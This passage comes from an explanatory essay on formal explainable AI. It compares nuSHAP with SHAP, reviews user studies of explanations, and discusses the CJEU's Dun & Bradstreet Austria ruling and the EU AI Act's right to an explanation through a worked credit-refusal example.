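nuSHAP was faster on six of the 11 datasets and slower on five, mostly where SHAP needed less than a second. Marques-Silva and colleagues conclude that there is "essentially no correlation" between the two tools. That is fair for the insurance data but not for the irises, where the rankings mostly agreed.

The digits are a harsh test, because two methods can pick neighbouring pixels with nearly the same meaning and still score 0. The average nuSHAP score of a pixel is also 1/784, or about 0.0013, which is less than the permitted error. The guarantee on the estimates therefore does not ensure that the pixels are ranked correctly, although the actual errors may be much smaller.

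A disagreement between the SHAP and nuSHAP rankings does not by itself show which is wrong. Marques-Silva and colleagues conclude that SHAP's is wrong because nuSHAP is "*guaranteed* not to mislead". They use "mislead" to mean giving a score that conflicts with relevance, so the experiment supports their conclusion only for readers who already accept relevance as the standard.

The guarantee also covers only the sample. Suppose a bank's model approves an applicant but would refuse her if only her gender were different. If the sample contains no one who differs from her only in gender, and every refused applicant in it has a different income from hers, income alone suffices to explain the approval. If one of those refused applicants differs from her only in income, income is the only explanation, and gender scores 0. SHAP also relies on samples and can miss the effect too, but nuSHAP's zero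 looks like a proof that gender was irrelevant.

A solver could remove this weakness for models that are easy to explain, such as decision trees, by testing each set against the whole feature space. But nobody has found an efficient way to compute the new scores exactly, even for these models. Efficient algorithms for exact SHAP scores do exist for some families of models, including decision trees. In July 2026, Marques-Silva still described nuSHAP as a prototype.

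## Experiments on whether people understand such explanations

Marques-Silva and colleagues count a score as misleading if it conflicts with relevance, so they could prove without a user study that nuSHAP never misleads. Researchers in formal explainable AI often treat understanding similarly, assuming that short explanations are easy to understand. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* treats interpretability as succinctness, though it acknowledges that most researchers consider interpretability subjective. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring* (2025) attributes the preference for small sets of features to a "widely held belief" that they are easier to interpret because they contain less information.

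### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have tested this belief on formal explanations themselves. Six searches of arXiv and two of the wider web found no experiment that gave people provably correct abductive or contrastive explanations of a trained classifier. The searches could have missed studies that use other terms, such as "rules".

The closest thing to a test of abductive explanations is an experiment with Anchors, which also returns sets of feature values but doesn't prove that they are sufficient. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), participants made predictions about people in census data or in the COMPAS data on reoffending. One group worked alone, another saw an AI's prediction, and a third saw the prediction with an explanation from Anchors. The AI was right in about 84% of the census cases and 69% of the COMPAS cases. Seeing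 its predictions tended to improve people's decisions, but there was no conclusive evidence that the explanations improved them further. Provably sufficient explanations might have helped more, but they would also have been longer.

The evidence is more directly relevant to contrastive explanations, because experiments have tested counterfactual explanations, which are very similar. A counterfactual explanation gives new values for some features that would lead to another class. If the model does return that class, the changed features are a weak contrastive explanation, because the definition requires only one such input. However, some of the changes in a counterfactual may be unnecessary.

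*The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust* compared two programs that generate counterfactuals, one of which takes the user's feedback into account. Of 101 participants, 70 completed the experiment successfully. Explanations from the program with feedback improved task performance, comprehension, satisfaction and trust. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), which concerns software agents that act on goals and beliefs, cites a study of self-driving cars. Participants who received contrastive explanations understood the car no better than those who received ordinary "why" explanations, but they were better at assigning accountability for a collision or near miss.

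### Flowers, mushrooms and cacti

*The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (Saribatur, Langer and Schmid, 2026) tested logical explanations directly, although the explanations were not of a trained model. Participants learned to recognise flowers that have a scent, mushrooms that are "tolerant" and cacti that grow slowly. For each kind, they studied two examples from the class, each with an explanation. They then classified six new specimens without explanations, three of which belonged to the class.

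The researchers wrote the rules themselves. In a simplified version of the flower task, a flower has a scent if it has spiky leaves, its head is larger than its leaves, and it needs water. It needs water if it grows in water or mud. The default explanation for a flower that grows in water lists everything the rules used: the spiky leaves, the head larger than the leaves, and the water it grows in.

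The experiment compared this with two kinds of simplification. *Removal* drops details that make no difference within the task. If all the flowers have spiky leaves, the explanation omits the leaves. *Clustering* merges values that lead to the same result, so "water" becomes "water or mud". The researchers randomly assigned participants to default explanations (19 people), clustering (19), removal (15) or both (44). These add up to 97, but the paper gives a total of 99.

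The table compares each group with the default group. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the type of explanation had no effect.

| Measure | Clustering | Removal | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new specimens | higher (p = 0.009) | no significant difference | higher (p = 0.016) |
| Time per answer | no significant difference | no significant difference | shorter (p = 0.018) |
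| Confidence | no significant difference | no significant difference | no significant difference |

Saribatur and colleagues conclude that clustering improves understanding and removal reduces effort. The evidence for both effects is rather weak. People who received only removal were not significantly faster than the default group. The evidence for removal comes from the group that received both simplifications, which was also faster than the group that received only clustering. The p-values for accuracy seem to be uncorrected for multiple comparisons. Four groups allow six comparisons, so the strictest common correction would require a p-value below 0.0083, and neither accuracy result meets that threshold.

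Clustering also gives people more information, which may account for some of the gain in accuracy. Someone who reads "water or mud" knows what to do with a flower that grows in mud, while someone who reads only "water" has to work it out.

Participants had a fair sense of when they were right. On a scale from 0 to 100, their confidence averaged 80 for correct answers and 69 for wrong ones. They correctly classified 82% of the specimens that belonged to the class but only 70% of those that didn't. They did not rate any type of explanation as more useful than the others.

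These explanations are close in form to abductive ones. The default explanation in the simplified flower task is an abductive explanation over all possible flowers, because without any one of its three conditions the flower might have no scent. Removal has the same effect as restricting the guarantee to inputs that can occur, which here are flowers with spiky leaves. Clustering resembles an inflated explanation, which gives a range of values instead of a single one. The experiment therefore offers some support for inflated explanations over plain ones.

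The setting is much simpler than a trained model, though. Each specimen had only six attributes, and the rules combined a few conditions that all had to hold, whereas a boosted model can have many unrelated explanations for the same decision. The researchers checked which details were irrelevant for both the example and test specimens, so nobody could go wrong by ignoring a removed detail. A bank that leaves out a detail because it made no difference for past applicants can't be sure it will make no difference for the next one.

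### How much of a proof people want to see

Removing details can also make an explanation less satisfying. In *Explainable agency*, Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied a logic-based system that draws conclusions such as "this vessel is fishing illegally" and records its reasoning as a proof. They shortened the proofs in three ways: dropping trivial logical steps, dropping the general rules that connect facts to conclusions, and dropping background knowledge. They then translated the shortened proofs into plain English.

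Each participant saw six pairs of explanations, each pair containing a shorter and a fuller one, and rated both on five questions about clarity, detail, satisfaction, completeness and trustworthiness. The scenarios concerned weather events and illegal activity at sea. The researchers recruited 123 people online and kept the answers of 111. In 10 of the 18 pairs, participants rated the fuller explanation significantly higher on all five questions.

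Despite the preference for detail, 65% of participants thought the fuller version contained no additional helpful information when it only added trivial steps. In a heatwave scenario, the extra background knowledge included the fact that 35 degrees is more than 24 or 25, which participants dismissed as common sense. Five people with a defence background gave similar answers. Because illegal fishing "needn't involve any actual fish", one valued a footnote with its legal definition.

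Participants often found the rules that connect facts to a conclusion helpful. One complained that an explanation of fog was "disjointed" without them. An abductive explanation always lacks these rules, because it lists the facts that guarantee a decision but leaves out the solver's proof connecting those facts to the decision. A shorter list would still lack them. However, Blom and colleagues measured how people rated the explanations and did not test their understanding, so the explanations that included the rules may have been more satisfying without being more informative.

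### Fraud analysts and Shapley values

In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) measured decisions as well as opinions. They recruited 37 analysts, some of whom review fraud cases professionally, and collected 3,735 case reviews. The cases came from five datasets, including real financial transactions. Analysts saw a model's risk score, usually with a bar chart of Shapley values and a short text based on them, and decided whether the case was risky.

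The experiment compared eight variants of the Shapley value, which differ in what they substitute for unknown features. The table gives odds ratios for five of them. For accuracy and confidence, a ratio of 1 means no change compared with seeing no explanation. For clarity, it means the average for all explanations.

| Values substituted for unknown features | Accuracy | Clarity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
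| Zero | 1.04 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
| The feature's average | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.49 |
| Random values, each feature separately | 1.19 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| Values typical of similar cases | 0.99 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
| Values from counterfactual cases | 1.02 | 1.25 | 1.55 |

None of the eight variants reliably improved accuracy, but several made analysts clearly more confident. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a serious risk of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. A modest gain in accuracy is still possible, because the margin of error for the variant with the highest accuracy runs from an odds ratio of about 0.8 to about 1.7.

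They also tested whether standard quality metrics predict how people respond to explanations. These metrics measure, for example, whether the model becomes less certain when the highest-scoring features are removed, and whether similar cases get similar explanations. None of the metrics was associated with greater clarity or confidence. Explanations that concentrated on a few features were associated with lower confidence, contrary to the usual assumption that they are easier to understand.

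Lower confidence is not necessarily a fault, since other variants made analysts more confident without making them more accurate. But the result is a warning for formal researchers, who also rely on a metric, the number of features, that they have not tested on people. The audit did not include scores based on abductive explanations, so it is unknown whether those would help analysts more.

### Three misreadings of a correct explanation

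An abductive explanation guarantees that the model gives the same class to every input with certain feature values, but readers can easily take it to mean more.

People may think that a feature sufficient for a prediction also causes the predicted outcome. Suppose a model predicts a high risk of stroke for everyone who takes a certain blood thinner, because doctors prescribe it to patients with heart problems. "Takes the blood thinner" is then an abductive explanation of the prediction. A patient who concludes that the drug causes strokes and stops taking it raises their actual risk of stroke, even if the model now predicts a lower one.

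*Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* (2022) reports that counterfactual explanations made people more likely to believe that the features an AI used were causes in the real world. The effect was fairly small. In a second experiment, with 271 participants, a note explaining that AI systems capture correlations and not necessarily causes weakened the effect. A similar note would be easy to attach to an abductive explanation.

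Readers may also mistake one explanation for a complete account. In the earlier admissions example, a successful applicant who sees only the explanation "work experience and good grades" might conclude that the entrance exam didn't count. But with poor grades, the same applicant would have needed the exam to get in. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) notes that a decision can have very many such explanations, so showing them all is often impractical.

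Xuan, Small and colleagues, in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, studied this kind of over-interpretation with 200 participants and four types of explanation, all faithful to simple, transparent models. Participants judged one statement about what an explanation conveyed and another about something it left open. The types that people understood best, such as feature importance, were also the ones they most often read too much into, and those who did so tended to be overconfident. Counterfactual explanations were harder to understand but less misleading. The study did not test abductive explanations, but a short list of facts looks easy to understand, so people may read too much into these as well.

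Finally, readers may take the proof as evidence that the decision is right. Suppose a model has learned to diagnose pneumonia from a label that one hospital prints on its X-rays. The pixels of the label are an abductive explanation, because any image that contains them gets the diagnosis. The proof is valid even if the patient is healthy. A radiologist who sees the highlighted label would notice the problem, but someone who only reads "explanation proved correct" might trust the diagnosis more.

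People are better at catching errors when they can check an explanation against the task. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), an AI proposed an exit from a maze, and the explanation was the path to it, either highlighted on the maze or written as a list of turns. Following a highlighted path takes less effort than solving the maze, and a path that runs through a wall reveals a wrong answer. A sufficient set of features can't be checked this way. A loan officer can confirm that the applicant has the listed income and age, but this doesn't show whether the applicant will repay the loan.

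### Definitions that include a purpose

Explainability research commonly lacks evidence from people. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (*Position*) used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 77% proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined what the explanation was meant to achieve, and only 11% included a user study. The researchers checked 25 of the model's answers and agreed with 88%, so the 11% figures are only rough estimates.

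They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. The two most common difficulties, each named by 44.1% of respondents, were explaining the results to end users and knowing how to check the quality of an explanation. Only 11.8% had evaluated their explanations with a user study. Even so, about three quarters had found explanations at least moderately helpful. The researchers who ran the survey acknowledge that people who had a good experience may have been more willing to answer.

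Srinivas (2026) recalls that *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods* grew out of a 2023 workshop on practical uses of explanations. The organisers were surprised by how few papers on actual applications they received.

According to the paper, researchers should define what an explanation explains, for whom and for what purpose. They should also make claims that an experiment could refute and give any adjustable parameter a clear meaning. Formal explainable AI does well on some of these points, because its definitions are exact and a single counterexample refutes a false abductive explanation. But the definition of an abductive explanation mentions neither a reader nor a purpose. The distance ε in a distance-restricted explanation is also the kind of parameter the paper criticises, since nobody has worked out what it should be for a loan application.

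Moshkovitz and colleagues consider faithfulness to the model usually necessary but "rarely sufficient on its own". A counterfactual that requires someone to change their age or race can be perfectly faithful and still useless, as can a contrastive explanation that consists of the applicant's age. They recommend treating properties such as brevity as hypotheses to test separately for each task. An auditor looking for discrimination and an applicant deciding what to change before reapplying may need explanations of very different lengths.

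### Certifying systems instead of explaining them

In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) propose that we stop trying to explain black boxes to end users. Experts would instead test an AI system's outputs under standard protocols, document how well it performs in different settings, and certify it. People could then rely on outputs that qualified experts have verified, just as patients take prescription drugs without understanding the pharmacology because they trust their doctor and pharmacist.

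Their main logical argument concerns explanations that use a second, simpler model to represent the original. If the simpler model captures everything the original does, the original was never a black box and needed no explanation. If it doesn't, the explanation is incomplete or unfaithful, and someone has to explain how the two models differ, which may require a third model, and so on without end.

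Abductive explanations avoid this dilemma because they can be incomplete without being false. For the small network that computes "$x_1$ or $x_2$", the statement "whenever $x_1$ is 1, the class is 1" leaves out what happens when $x_1$ is 0 and doesn't describe the neurons, but it is exactly true of the original network and involves no second model. Afroogh and colleagues criticize only after-the-fact explanations of complex models that are meant to build users' trust, and they don't object to faithful technical analysis.

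Their concern about trust is harder to dismiss. They cite experiments in which people took the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI was competent, without judging the explanation's content. A proof could make this worse, because "proved" sounds as if it describes the decision itself.

However, certification cannot always replace explanations. A certificate might show that a bank's model predicts defaults correctly 95% of the time, but an applicant who was refused would still not know whether her case was among the 5% it gets wrong, or whether her gender played a part. She would not learn from an abductive explanation how often the model is right, either, so the two are useful for different questions. Solvers could also help with certification, for example by proving that changing gender alone never changes the model's decision, which testing on sample cases cannot establish.

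### Can an incorrect explanation be useful?

Researchers in formal explainable AI answer doubts about usefulness by arguing that an incorrect explanation can't be useful in high-stakes settings, so correctness has to come first. Marques-Silva calls rigour "paramount in high-stakes uses of AI".

There is evidence that incorrect explanations do harm. *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani with 41 participants. People were 9.8 times more likely to trust a flawed model when given a misleading explanation than when given none, although the model made the same wrong decisions in both cases. But Lakkaraju and Bastani designed the explanations to hide the model's flaws, so the accidental errors of a tool such as Anchors might have a smaller effect.

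The claim also goes too far if "incorrect" means "has at least one counterexample". A rule that holds for all but one in ten thousand applicants is incorrect in this sense, but it could still help an applicant decide what to change. Formal researchers accept this when they develop probabilistic explanations. A developer can also use an unreliable hint to find a bug, because rerunning the model will show whether the hint was right. Moshkovitz and colleagues allow that faithfulness may not be necessary when a user only wants to know whether to rely on a particular output. But for an auditor, the one exception could be the case of discrimination they are looking for, so the formal researchers' argument is convincing there.

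A provably correct explanation can still deceive if whoever provides it can choose among several. Suppose a bank's model refuses applicants who are in debt and either have a low income or are women. If it refuses a woman with debts and a low income, the decision has two abductive explanations, "debt and low income" and "debt and gender". If the bank shows her only the first, she gets a provably correct explanation but never learns that her gender was relevant. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026) lists choosing the best explanation to show a user as a challenge for the field.

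Researchers could test whether correct explanations help people predict a model's decisions. They could give one group abductive explanations of a random forest's decisions, another group Anchors explanations of the same decisions, and a third group no explanations. Everyone would then predict what the forest decides for new applicants, including some chosen as counterexamples to the Anchors explanations. Solvers can already explain many forests in less than a second, so recruiting participants would be the difficult part.

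## A refused credit applicant: what the law asks of an explanation

European courts have had to decide what counts as an adequate explanation without waiting for such experiments. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes a decision that significantly affects them. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted these words in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a dispute over a phone contract that cost €10 a month.

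### The refusal in Vienna

An Austrian mobile phone operator turned down a customer, known in the case as CK, because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that its trade secrets meant it did not have to disclose anything more. In October 2019 an Austrian federal court ruled against it. The company had given CK a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data had "equal weighting", and the court found that nobody could work out from this how the score came about.

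The ruling was final, but the company disclosed nothing more. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that CK already had enough information. CK then went to court. The Vienna Administrative Court noticed that her credit standing was very good according to the information she had received, although the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month.

The Vienna court appointed an expert, who listed the minimum that the company should disclose:

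- the personal data it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value it had assigned to her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted a list of the scores the same formula had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check all this. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR requires.

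### What the Court of Justice required

The Court of Justice held that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated procedure works and of its result. This had been in doubt because the regulation mentions an explanation only in its preamble. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) recounts that some scholars saw a full right to an explanation there, while others saw only a limited right to be informed. The Court argued from the purpose of the rule, reasoning that people can't properly use their GDPR right to contest automated decisions without understanding the reasons for them.

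A company must therefore explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied", in a concise and intelligible form, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. The complexity of the calculation does not excuse the company from this duty. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court added that the Vienna court "could" find it sufficient to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result, which permits such an explanation but does not require it. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain why the assessment behind the refusal differed from the result it had given CK.

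A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. The Court rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access when a trade secret was at stake. It left the dispute itself to the Vienna court, but its interpretation also binds other national courts, according to its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

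According to *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, an appeal court in Amsterdam required much less, holding that a company has to disclose only the aggregate weights of the factors. CK's case shows the weakness of this approach, since she learned something about the weights but still could not tell why the operator had refused her.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives people another right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask the organisation to explain the AI system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for organisations that use AI, notes that the right applies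 even if a human takes part in the decision. The GDPR provision, by contrast, covers only fully automated decisions. Systems that assess creditworthiness count as high-risk, according to *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) by Leaseurope, an association of leasing companies.

It is less clear whether anyone can use this right yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the Act's main rules on high-risk systems. For the group that includes credit scoring, they now start on 2 December 2027. The Act's general starting date is still 2 August 2026, as FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms. Article 86 is in a chapter that the postponement does not cover, so formally it has applied since that date.

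However, the postponed rules include the one that defines which systems are high-risk. If a high-risk system was already in use before the postponed rules start, the same regulation applies the Act to its operator only if the design changes significantly after that date. On a literal reading, these provisions exempt every credit-scoring system in use today until at least December 2027, and a private bank could stay exempt after that if it never changes its system significantly. This is an inference from the wording, and a court might read the provisions differently. For now, a refused applicant is better off relying on the GDPR.

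### One refusal, four explanations

Suppose a bank approves an application if the income is sufficient and there is no debt, or if there is a guarantor:

$$\text{approve} = (\text{income} \wedge \neg\,\text{debt}) \vee \text{guarantor}.$$

An applicant with a low income, a debt and no guarantor is automatically refused credit. A low income and no guarantor are enough for refusal, with or without a debt. A debt and no guarantor are also enough, whatever the income. A low income and a debt are not enough, because an applicant with both would be approved if they had a guarantor.

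The refusal also has two contrastive explanations. A guarantor alone would reverse it, and so would a sufficient income together with no debt. Changing only the income or only the debt would not reverse it.

| Explanation | What the bank could tell her | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Abductive: {income, guarantor} | "We refused because your income is too low and you have no guarantor." | debt |
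| Abductive: {debt, guarantor} | "We refused because you have a debt and no guarantor." | income |
| Contrastive: {guarantor} | "With a guarantor, we would have approved." | income and debt |
| Contrastive: {income, debt} | "With a sufficient income and no debt, we would have approved." | guarantor |

Each explanation of one kind is a minimal hitting set of the explanations of the other kind, as the theorem requires. A set that hits both {guarantor} and {income, debt} must contain the guarantor and either income or debt, which gives the two abductive explanations. Conversely, the guarantor alone hits both abductive explanations, and a set without the guarantor must contain both income and debt to hit them.

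The Court of Justice did not discuss formal explanations, so applying its standard to them requires interpretation. All four explanations are concise and intelligible, but each omits some of the data that the bank used. The Court wants people to understand which of their data went into the decision, so on a strict reading none of the four is enough by itself.

The omission can harm the applicant. Suppose the debt is an error in the bank's records. She has no reason to check those records if she hears only about her income and the missing guarantor. If she finds a better-paid job and applies again, the bank refuses her again because of the same error.

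The two contrastive explanations together would probably meet the standard: "We would have approved your application with a guarantor, or with a sufficient income and no debt." This sentence names all the data the bank used and describes how different data would have changed the result, as the Court suggested. It also states the bank's whole rule. The two abductive explanations together contain the same information, and they may suit Article 86 better, because "the main elements of the decision" sounds more like the reasons for the refusal.

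The bank would still have to add numbers to a contrastive explanation, which only lists features, because the Court referred to the *extent* to which different data would have changed the result. If the bank requires an income of €2,000 a month, the applicant needs to know that figure. A solver's counterexample may not reveal it, since the solver can return any income above the threshold, so the program has to search for the lowest income that would change the result.

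The Court's standard excludes some provably correct explanations. The interpolants for the heart attack network, with 51 conditions on average, would surely count as a complex mathematical formula. But a proof helps meet the requirement that an explanation describe what the company "actually applied". The operator refused CK, yet the information Dun & Bradstreet gave her pointed to a good rating. A formal explainer that analysed the right model could not produce this mismatch, because its explanation must imply the model's decision.

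### Listing the explanations and choosing among them

To give the applicant both contrastive explanations, the bank has to find them. A program can use the hitting-set theorem to list all the explanations of both kinds:

1. It starts with no features fixed. Approval is possible, so a contrastive explanation exists, and the deletion algorithm reduces the full set of features to {guarantor}. Every abductive explanation must therefore contain the guarantor.
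2. It fixes only the guarantor feature, at "none". Approval is still possible if income and debt both change, which gives {income, debt}. Every abductive explanation must also contain one of these two.
3. It fixes guarantor and income. The refusal is now certain, and {income, guarantor} is an abductive explanation.
4. It fixes guarantor and debt, and finds {debt, guarantor} in the same way.
5. Any further abductive explanation would have to contain the guarantor and either income or debt, but neither of the sets already found. This is impossible, so the list is complete.

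This is quick with three features, but the difficulty depends on the model. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) surveys the known results. Listing the contrastive explanations is easy for decision trees but NP-complete for monotonic classifiers, even though a single explanation is quick to find for both. The bank's rule is monotonic if having no debt counts as the higher value, so listing the explanations could be hard for a much larger rule of the same kind.

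When there are too many explanations to show, Audemard and colleagues, the team behind PyXAI, propose modelling the recipient's preferences and computing only the explanations that fit them best (*On Preferred Abductive Explanations for Decision Trees and Random Forests*, 2022). A simple version gives each feature a weight and looks for the explanation with the lowest total weight.

The weights need to be chosen carefully, because giving a low weight to a feature the applicant can change doesn't mean that changing it will get her the credit. Suppose she could repay her debt but can't raise her income, and debt is given a low weight so that the explanation includes something she can change. The program returns {debt, guarantor}. She repays the debt, applies again and is refused again because her income is still too low. The explanation was correct, but she treated it as advice, which abductive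 explanations are not meant to give.

### From a contrastive explanation to advice

Contrastive explanations are closer to advice because they describe changes that would have led to a different decision. But some of these changes are impossible, such as becoming ten years younger, and an explanation that names them helps only someone who wants to contest the decision.

A program can exclude contrastive explanations that require changing unchangeable features by fixing those features at their actual values. If no contrastive explanation remains, the fixed features are enough to guarantee the refusal, so they form a weak abductive explanation. In the example, suppose the applicant can neither raise her income nor find a guarantor. Changing her debt will not help, because her values for {income, guarantor} already guarantee the refusal. If the bank owes her an honest answer, it should tell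 her this.

Possible changes can also differ in how difficult they are. Both contrastive explanations are minimal, and {guarantor} has fewer features, but asking a relative to take on the risk may be harder than saving for two years. Advice therefore requires a measure of difficulty, which Artelt and colleagues say depends heavily on the use case. Many tools simply use a mathematical distance between the old and the new data.

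A contrastive explanation may also stop being valid before the applicant can act on it. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) gives the example of a loan applicant who needs two years to make the recommended change and assumes that the advice will still hold when she is two years older. The explanation does not guarantee this, because it rests on a single input with a different class, and in that input her age is unchanged.

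A solver could check the advice by explaining the approval it is supposed to lead to. In the example, an applicant with a guarantor gets approved whatever her income and debt are, so {guarantor} is an abductive explanation of the new decision, and the advice still holds if her other features change. If the approval also depended on age, the solver would find a counterexample, and the bank could add a condition such as "if you apply before you turn 60". The guarantee would still end when the bank replaces its model. For ReLU networks, finding the smallest change that works for a whole set of possible future models is NP-hard, according to Artelt and colleagues.

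### How hard it is to find the cheapest change

For a decision tree or a linear classifier, a program can find the smallest change that reverses a decision in polynomial time. For ReLU networks the problem is NP-complete, and for models that add up the outputs of many trees it is NP-hard. Artelt and colleagues asked whether a program could at least get close to the best answer. They studied a common formulation in which the program looks for an input $x'$ that minimises

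$$\big(h(x') - y\big)^2 + \lambda \cdot \text{cost}(x, x').$$

Here $h(x')$ is the model's output, $y$ is the output the user wants, and λ determines how much the cost of the change counts. They proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a result within even an exponentially large factor of the minimum. This holds for models with yes/no features, including networks with a single hidden layer, sums of trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers.

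The theorem matters less for advice to loan applicants than it seems. If we measure a change by the number of features it alters, then with 20 features every useful change measures between 1 and 20, which can't account for an exponential factor. That factor must come from the first term, which is large when the program fails to reach the desired output at all. A bank already knows some inputs that lead to approval, because it has approved other people. Matching any of their files would alter at most 20 times as many features as the best change. That is poor advice, but a program can start from it and drop unnecessary changes one by one.

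Artelt and colleagues suggest settling for changes that are good enough, and note that heuristics often find useful ones. They are more worried that nobody has studied the complexity of *causal* counterfactuals, which account for how one change causes others. An applicant who takes a second job to raise her income may have to take on debt to buy a car for the commute. The formula above treats income and debt as if she could change each separately.

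### Testing whether a protected feature mattered

The data the expert listed in CK's case included her sex and date of birth. Someone in her position may want to know whether her sex affected the decision. The obvious test, changing her sex in the file and running the model again, can miss such an effect.

The bank in the example refuses applicants who are in debt and either have a low income or are women. For a woman with a debt and a low income, changing her sex alone makes no difference, because the low income still leads to refusal. But her sex is relevant, since "debt and female" is an abductive explanation. A program can establish this without listing all the explanations, by finding a set of features that guarantees the decision but no longer does once sex is removed. One such set is {debt, sex}. Any abductive explanation inside it must contain sex, because otherwise the set would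 still guarantee the decision after sex was removed.

An auditor can also test the whole model at once. The solver looks for two applicants who are identical except for the protected feature $s$ and get different decisions:

$$\exists x, x' \in \mathbb{F}.\ \Big(\bigwedge_{i \neq s} x_i = x'_i\Big) \wedge \kappa(x) \neq \kappa(x').$$

If no two inputs that differ only in the protected feature receive different classes, that feature is irrelevant to every decision the model can make. Suppose the feature did belong to some contrastive explanation. Changing all the features in that explanation would alter the class, but making the same changes without the protected one would not, because the explanation is minimal. The two resulting inputs would then be a pair of the kind the solver failed to find.

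With some exceptions, the GDPR forbids basing automated decisions on special categories of data, such as health or ethnic origin. The regulation does not define "based on" mathematically, and relevance is one reasonable way to make the phrase precise.

But a model can discriminate by ethnic origin without having it as an input, for example through the applicant's address. A proof that ethnic origin is irrelevant is then trivial and gives an auditor no evidence about whether the model discriminates. To detect such discrimination, the auditor needs data about the ethnic origin of real applicants, which the GDPR normally protects. The European Union extended the exception for this purpose in 2026. Organisations that use high-risk systems, as well as those that supply them, may now process such data to find and correct bias if strictly necessary.

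### Who can check the proof

Every proof in this example requires the bank's rule, which a refused applicant doesn't have. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev regard direct access to the model as crucial when explanations must be rigorous. Without that access, the applicant can check that the bank has her data right and look for someone who shares the values cited in the explanation but got a different decision, as Clive did when he compared notes with Bessie. Finding such a person refutes an abductive explanation, but failing to find one doesn't prove it correct.

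The expert in Vienna wanted a list of other scores, which would have made this search more systematic, but it would still have checked only a sample. The list would also have contained other people's data. The Court of Justice treats such data like trade secrets, so the company must show them to the authority or court, which decides what to pass on to the applicant.

The same procedure could work for formal explanations. The company would give the model to the authority or to a court-appointed expert, who would run the solver and tell the applicant the result without revealing the formula. When a credit agency calculates the score and another company makes the decision, the expert would need information from both, because the agency's model accounts for the score but not the minimum the other company requires. The expert would also have to confirm that the model provided is the one that produced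 the refusal. This was far from certain in CK's case, since the result the company had given her did not match the assessment that led to her being refused the contract.
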